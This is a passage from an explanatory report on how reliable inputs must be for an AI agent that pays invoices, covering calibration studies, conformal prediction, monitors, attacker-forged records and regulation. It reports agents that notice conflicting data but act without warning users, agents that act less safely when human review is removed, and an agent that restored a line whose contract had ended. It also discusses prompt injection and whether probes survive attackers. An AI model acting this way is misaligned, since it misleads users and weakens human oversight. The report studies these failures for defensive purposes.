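Searching made the model more confident in wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search returns pages whether or not they contain the answer. If so, running code would not protect against overconfidence when a program runs normally but returns a wrong number.

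They then trained agents with a reward for accurate confidence. On a set of unfamiliar questions, the small model's calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192, but its AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.763. The training reduced overconfidence much more than it improved the model's ability to identify its own mistakes. Another reward lowered calibration error on Natural Questions to 0.091 but cut the share of correct answers from 43.1% to 22.3%, because an agent could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. A calibration requirement therefore needs an accompanying accuracy requirement. All the models had seven billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

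Contradictory sources should lower confidence, but *NOVA* (2026) found that they didn't in two small models. When a passage with the right answer appeared alongside one that contradicted it, the models chose one of the answers and were, on average, about as confident as with the correct passage alone. Adding irrelevant passages made them more confident.

Other studies of irrelevant text have less consistent results. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones reduced accuracy and certainty on two of three test sets, and made little difference on the third, where the models already did well. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports worse calibration when none of the retrieved documents was useful, but underconfidence on most types of question when one was. Whether irrelevant text raises or lowers confidence probably depends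 on the model and on how researchers measure confidence.

The result on contradictions matters most for the invoice agent. If the email and the bank record give different account numbers, the agent's confidence may not change at all. An ordinary program that compares the two numbers would be a better monitor than that confidence.

### Confidence and robustness on longer tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

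Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on customer service, most models' confidence was about as useful as a random number for deciding which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company could therefore estimate fairly well how often such an agent fails and still not know which payments to stop.

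These agents also rated their confidence too late for a monitor to use, after they had finished and a refund or payment would already have gone through. To stop a bad payment, a company would have to make the agent propose it, rate its confidence, and wait for separate software to release the money.

The study's robustness results look better, with most models keeping nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed. But about 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, which are all obvious to an agent. Faults also reached the agents in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), because the program chose 20% of calls for a fault, then retried each of those up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than tool faults did for several models. Rabanser and colleagues left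 deliberate attacks out of the study.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses a model's scores to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, even if the model is badly calibrated. It is the closest statistical equivalent of a protection level.

Suppose the company has 99 past invoices for which it knows the correct account. For each one, it calculates how poorly that account fitted the agent's evidence, for example as 1 minus the probability the agent gave it. To allow an error rate of 5%, the company takes the 95th smallest of the 99 scores as its threshold. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score ranked

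⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new invoice, the company keeps every account whose score is at or below the threshold. This set will contain the correct account at least 95% of the time. If the set holds a single account, the agent pays it. If it holds two, someone phones the supplier.

The guarantee holds on average over all invoices, so the error rate could be higher among the ones the agent pays without a call, which are those with only one account in the set. A stricter limit also needs more data, with at least 999 past invoices for a limit of one error in 1,000.

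The more serious limitation is that the new invoices must resemble the old ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the company's mix of suppliers changes, the old threshold may be wrong. Some extensions of the method adjust the threshold as conditions change, but these require either information about how the inputs have changed or prompt reports of errors. The company may not hear about a misdirected payment until the supplier complains weeks later.

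An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. If a thief's email persuades the agent that the thief's account is 99% likely to be right, that account may be the only one in the set. Suppose the set contains the true account for 95% of ordinary invoices and none of the fraudulent ones. If 2% of invoices are fraudulent, the overall figure falls only to about 93%, even though the guarantee fails on every fraudulent invoice, where it matters.

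### Agents that name a problem and act anyway

An agent can notice signs that an input is wrong and still use it without warning the user. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong result from the code tool. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of their runs, and in most of these runs the reasoning also contained the correct value. But the final answers warned the user in only 12 of 528 runs. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of answers that adopted a wrong search or code result included a warning, and the figure was 1.5% without one model that warned unusually often.

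A company could monitor the reasoning instead of the answer, but this evidence doesn't show how well that would work. It covers only runs in which the agent adopted an error, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The results also vary by developer. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of such code runs, though OpenAI provides summaries of the reasoning, which may omit doubts.

The same gap appears when the action itself is dangerous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, most of them from 2024, on 328 situations in which an agent had done something risky. Given a general description of the situation, every model recognised the risk at least 98% of the time. The average fell to 78% when the models read the record of the agent's work. When they had to choose the next action themselves, they acted safely in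 only 5% to 26% of cases.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Every situation in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The third test used only situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also included safe situations and tested 20 newer models. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was no safe way, and the agent should have stopped or suggested something else, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases. Models that described the risk in their reasoning generally acted more safely, but about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were unsafe even when it had spelled out the consequences.

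Human oversight also affected the models' caution. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for human review before the action took effect, and the model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. An agent's caution in a supervised trial is therefore weak evidence of how it will act when it pays invoices without review.

### Signals that could serve as a monitor

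A separate reviewer can catch risks that the agent doing the task would act on. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action and send risky ones back. This raised the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely from 18% to 80%. Only adding safety instructions to its prompt raised it to 55%.

A monitor could also read the model's internal activations and stop the agent when they indicate an error in a tool output. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to tell correct code outputs from altered ones. The probes were almost perfect in three models (AUROC 0.993 to 1.000). One of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, had adopted 55% of the altered outputs, so information about the error was present inside the model even when its answer was wrong. But the probes were tested on arithmetic, where the model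 can often work out roughly what the answer should be. Nobody has shown that they work on facts the model cannot know, or against an attacker who knows about the probes.

At present, an agent's own signals could meet the 90% requirement only for narrow tasks, such as calculations it can redo, and only if software makes it check. For other quiet failures, its doubts are a reason to make extra phone calls, but no call should be skipped just because the agent has no doubts. The agent may read nothing that shows the furniture maker's old account has closed, so a monitor also needs an independent record to check against. EGNOS, for example, uses the known positions of its ground stations.

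## What a written input requirement would contain

Suppose the company writes down how good its bank records must be before the invoice agent may pay from them. It starts from the harm it will tolerate, as aircraft designers do, and sets a limit of one payment to a wrong account in every 100,000. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is one misdirected payment about every eight years. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a real company would have to choose its own target and measure the rest on its own systems.

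### From the tolerable loss to the bank record

Without an attacker, money goes to the wrong account only if the bank record is wrong, the agent adopts the error and a later check misses it. Suppose the agent adopts 40% of the wrong account numbers it receives, and a clerk who reviews payments before their release misses 5% of the wrong ones. If p is the share of payments for which the bank record is wrong, the company needs

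p × 0.4 × 0.05 ≤ 0.00001,

so p can be at most 0.00001 / (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000. The limit counts payments, not suppliers, because a wrong record does more harm if the supplier sends an invoice every week than if it sends one a year.

By the rule of three, finding no errors in about 6,000 records drawn at random from payments would support this limit at 95% confidence. Testing the final rate directly would take about 300,000 runs without a bad payment, or 25 years of the company's invoices.

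To get this saving, testers must also establish the other two figures. They could plant 300 wrong account numbers and accept the 40% figure if the agent adopts no more than 105 of them. They could then show the clerk 300 wrong payments and accept the 5% figure if the clerk misses no more than eight. Each of the three results has up to a 5% chance of being misleading, so confidence that all three limits hold could be as low as 85%. Raising it to 95% would take about 8,200 clean records instead of 6,000, and somewhat stricter tests of the agent and the clerk.

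The clerk's test payments should be ones the agent has already got wrong, since those errors may be harder to spot than average. The clerk also needs a source other than the bank record to check against, or every wrong record will pass. The table shows how much the limit depends on these two figures.

| Wrong numbers the agent adopts | Wrong payments the clerk misses | Wrong records allowed per 10,000 payments | Clean records needed |
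|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40 | 750 |
| 40% | 5% | 5 | 6,000 |
| 100% | 5% | 2 | 15,000 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.25 | 120,000 |

For an account number, which the agent can't check from memory, the third row may be more realistic than the second.

The company could also try to meet the limit by setting a maximum age. If 2% of suppliers change banks each year, as before, and records have no other errors, someone must have confirmed the account within the past nine days. With 2,000 suppliers, that would take more than 200 phone calls a day, so the company would probably prefer to add a second source.

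### Two sources with a shared cause

Suppose the agent pays only if the bank record and the invoice show the same account. Each source is wrong for 1 payment in 100, which is 20 times the limit for a single source. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only 1 payment in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), so the pair passes easily. The two sources disagree on about 2% of invoices, so the company makes about 20 calls a month.

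This calculation cautiously assumes that two wrong sources always agree. Two unrelated typing errors would almost never produce the same account number, and the mismatch would stop the payment, but two documents that both give the supplier's old account would match.

Now suppose that 5% of each source's errors have a cause that affects both. For example, a clerk may have updated the bank record from an earlier invoice that was itself wrong. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. Both sources are then wrong with probability

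0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059.

That is about 5.9 in 10,000, so the pair fails. The shared cause alone uses up the whole allowance. To pass, the company must reduce the shared portion to about 4% of errors or make both sources more accurate. Halving each source's error rate, with 5% of errors still shared, would lower the figure to 2.7 in 10,000.

The shared portion of errors is hard to measure precisely. Among 6,000 payments, each source would have about 60 errors, and about three of them would be shared, which is too few to reliably tell a shared portion of 5% from 4%. The auditor could instead check 6,000 payments and require that the two sources are never both wrong, but that takes as many checks as a single source would have needed. Even a pair with fully independent errors would fail this test almost half the time, because about 0.6 double errors are expected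 by chance. Two mediocre sources therefore need fewer checks than one good one only if the company can show where each got its information.

Agreement between the sources may also make the agent less sceptical. If it adopts every account number that two sources confirm, the limit falls to 2 in 10,000. The independent pair still meets this limit, but the pair with a shared cause exceeds it almost threefold.

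### When an attacker controls the record

None of these rates applies once a thief can alter the bank record, because the record is then certain to be wrong for the payment the thief has chosen. The chance of success per attempt becomes 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%, which is 2,000 times the target. A thief who adapts the attack will probably succeed more often.

The requirement then has to specify whether the account number comes from a trusted anchor, such as the list of verified accounts, or from a vote among more than 2k control domains, where k is the corruption budget. If it comes from an anchor, the limit of 5 in 10,000 applies to the list, because even a verified account can go out of date.

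Put together, the company's requirement might look like this.

| Clause | Illustrative value | Evidence | If the company replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to a wrong account | At most 1 in 100,000 | The company's own decision | Unchanged |
| Wrong account numbers the agent adopts | At most 40% | 300 planted errors | Measure again |
| Wrong payments the clerk misses | At most 5% | 300 planted payments | Measure again, as the new model may make less obvious errors |
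| Bank records that are wrong | At most 5 per 10,000 payments | 6,000 clean records | The records are the same, but the limit changes |
| Errors that two sources share | At most 4% | The origin of each source | Unchanged, unless the model itself extracts the data |
| Origin of the account number | Trusted anchor, or more than 2k control domains | A list of who can alter each source | Unchanged |
| Missing or conflicting account numbers | Withhold payment and phone the supplier | Tests of the payment software | Unchanged if software enforces it |

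If the replacement model adopts 60% of wrong numbers, the limit on bank records falls from 5 to 3.3 in 10,000. Unchanged records that met the old limit would no longer qualify. The worst-case limit of 2 in 10,000 would still apply after any change of model, as long as the clerk's miss rate stayed at or below 5%.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Official texts mostly name qualities and procedures and leave the numbers to the developer. The closest to a requirement on live inputs is in the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning (2024), which says a developer should build a system that can "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" (ODD stands for operational design domain). The developer sets these boundaries, which cover the range of each input and how its values are distributed.

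Such a monitor suits a camera, where brightness or blur can drift outside the tested range. It would not flag the furniture maker's old account number, because the format is right and the company has paid that account many times.

EASA also lists attributes that data must have, including accuracy, resolution, traceability and timeliness. It takes them mainly from ED-76A, the European equivalent of DO-200B, and expects stricter requirements for more critical systems. However, these attributes apply to the data that developers use to train, test and verify a model, not to the records it reads later. For live operation, EASA asks for an indication of the system's confidence in its output, but for current agents this is a poor guide to which payments to stop. It also asks for logs of inputs and outputs detailed enough to reconstruct an accident, and these would help a company measure its own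 fault rates.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its replies by September. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present. An invoice agent that pays without approval would belong in that category if it worked in aviation.

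In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Similarly, the company in the invoice example can accept worse input records if there is a better check on the agent's output.

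Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. It sets no numbers for these attributes, although the provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also include "specifications for the input data" where appropriate, which could look much like the company's table. Article 26 makes organisations that use a high-risk system responsible for ensuring that any input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative", though an outdated bank record could meet both criteria.

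The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Paying invoices isn't a listed use, so the company would probably have no duty under Article 15 even then.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a process in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Before deployment, developers should demonstrate that a system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", a level that each organisation chooses. This corresponds to the first row of the company's table, but NIST leaves the organisation to work out what the tolerance implies for inputs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) summarises a newer NIST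 draft that also sets out a process, a four-stage method for evaluations that runs from stating the objectives to questioning the resulting evidence. In February 2026, NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, whose subjects include security and identity.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Its first risk is "Agent Goal Hijack", which includes indirect prompt injection, and its sixth is "Memory & Context Poisoning". OWASP advises developers to treat natural-language inputs, including retrieved documents, "as untrusted". This requirement is based on an attribute, the input's origin, and gives no number. It is close to the rule on origin that the company needs against a thief, but it offers much less protection against honest mistakes in a database that everyone trusts.

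### Evidence that the requirement is met

Several proposals from 2026 concern the evidence column of the company's table. In one, Pan and colleagues adapt the reliability case, a written argument that a system performs its function under stated conditions. The case needs to define failure, describe those conditions and report measured results for the exact system in use. The evidence expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change, so the case should list the events that require new tests. For the invoice agent, these would include a new model or a new wrapper around the purchasing database.

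Pan and colleagues also point out that organisations rarely record how many opportunities a system has had to fail. Ten wrong payments mean little unless the company knows how many payments the agent made and how many records it read. Unlike a task-completion score, their approach counts it as a success when an agent stops because its evidence is incomplete.

The evidence behind the table's rows also varies in strength. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes a ledger that records each requirement with the kind of claim its evidence supports. A claim can hold exactly, hold on a named set of tests, put a bound on a risk, or only describe what happened. If software blocks every payment to an account that isn't on the verified list, the company can make an exact claim. The figure of 5 in 10,000 is a bound on a risk, and no matter how many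 records the auditor reads, it can't become an exact claim. The ledger then marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

Huang tested the idea on 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent. The benchmark scored 231 of them as failures. Adding a check of company rules, a check of whether the agent's reasons still held, and a monitor that predicts failure raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. A flag doesn't prove that a run failed, and Huang stresses that the 49 unflagged runs aren't evidence of compliance. The monitor and the benchmark agreed on 161 flagged runs, compared with 93 expected by chance, but this wasn't independent confirmation because both relied on the same labels.

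The most useful part of Huang's work for input requirements is its distinction between the recorded state and the true state. Software can enforce the rule "never restore a line whose record shows an ended contract", but it can enforce "never restore a line whose contract has ended" only if the records are complete and up to date. Similarly, payment software can guarantee that money goes only to the account in the bank record. The limit of 5 in 10,000 sets how often money sent to that account may fail to go to the supplier.

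A company can also verify a record and still give the agent something different. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied this in a system where language models judge the recorded steps of agents. They propose four obligations for the software that prepares the model's input:

- The required content survives conversion into text.
- The checking programs cover every requirement assigned to them.
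- A failed check stops any later use.
- The model reads exactly the data that the software last checked.

Their own pipeline violated all four, the last two in tests with deliberately introduced faults. The conversion program had dropped every tool call, leaving 53 of 60 steps blank. The files still matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes) because the software calculated the hashes after the tool calls were dropped. For every blank step, the judge based on Claude Opus 5 declined at least once to give a verdict. The other four judges sometimes declined but also reported errors in blank steps.

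Three added controls stopped 18 of 19 constructed faults before anything read the data, and the remaining fault, an outdated script, never ran. The simplest control, halting whenever a step failed, stopped 11 of the 18. These results come from one pipeline for judging agents, so they don't show how often such faults occur in agents that act. But the obligations are easy to apply to those agents too. If the wrapper drops the bank record's field marking an account as closed, as ClinVar's wrapper drops a field, the agent receives an incomplete record, even though the record was copied without error.

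Xia and colleagues also had two checking programs, written separately from the same plan. The plan required every tool result to match a tool call. Both programs checked that each call had a result but not that each result had a call, so both accepted a result that no call had requested. In the invoice agent, such a result could be a forged bank record inserted without any lookup. The company could make the same mistake if it gave its table to two teams and counted their checks as independent, because both teams might misread the same clause.
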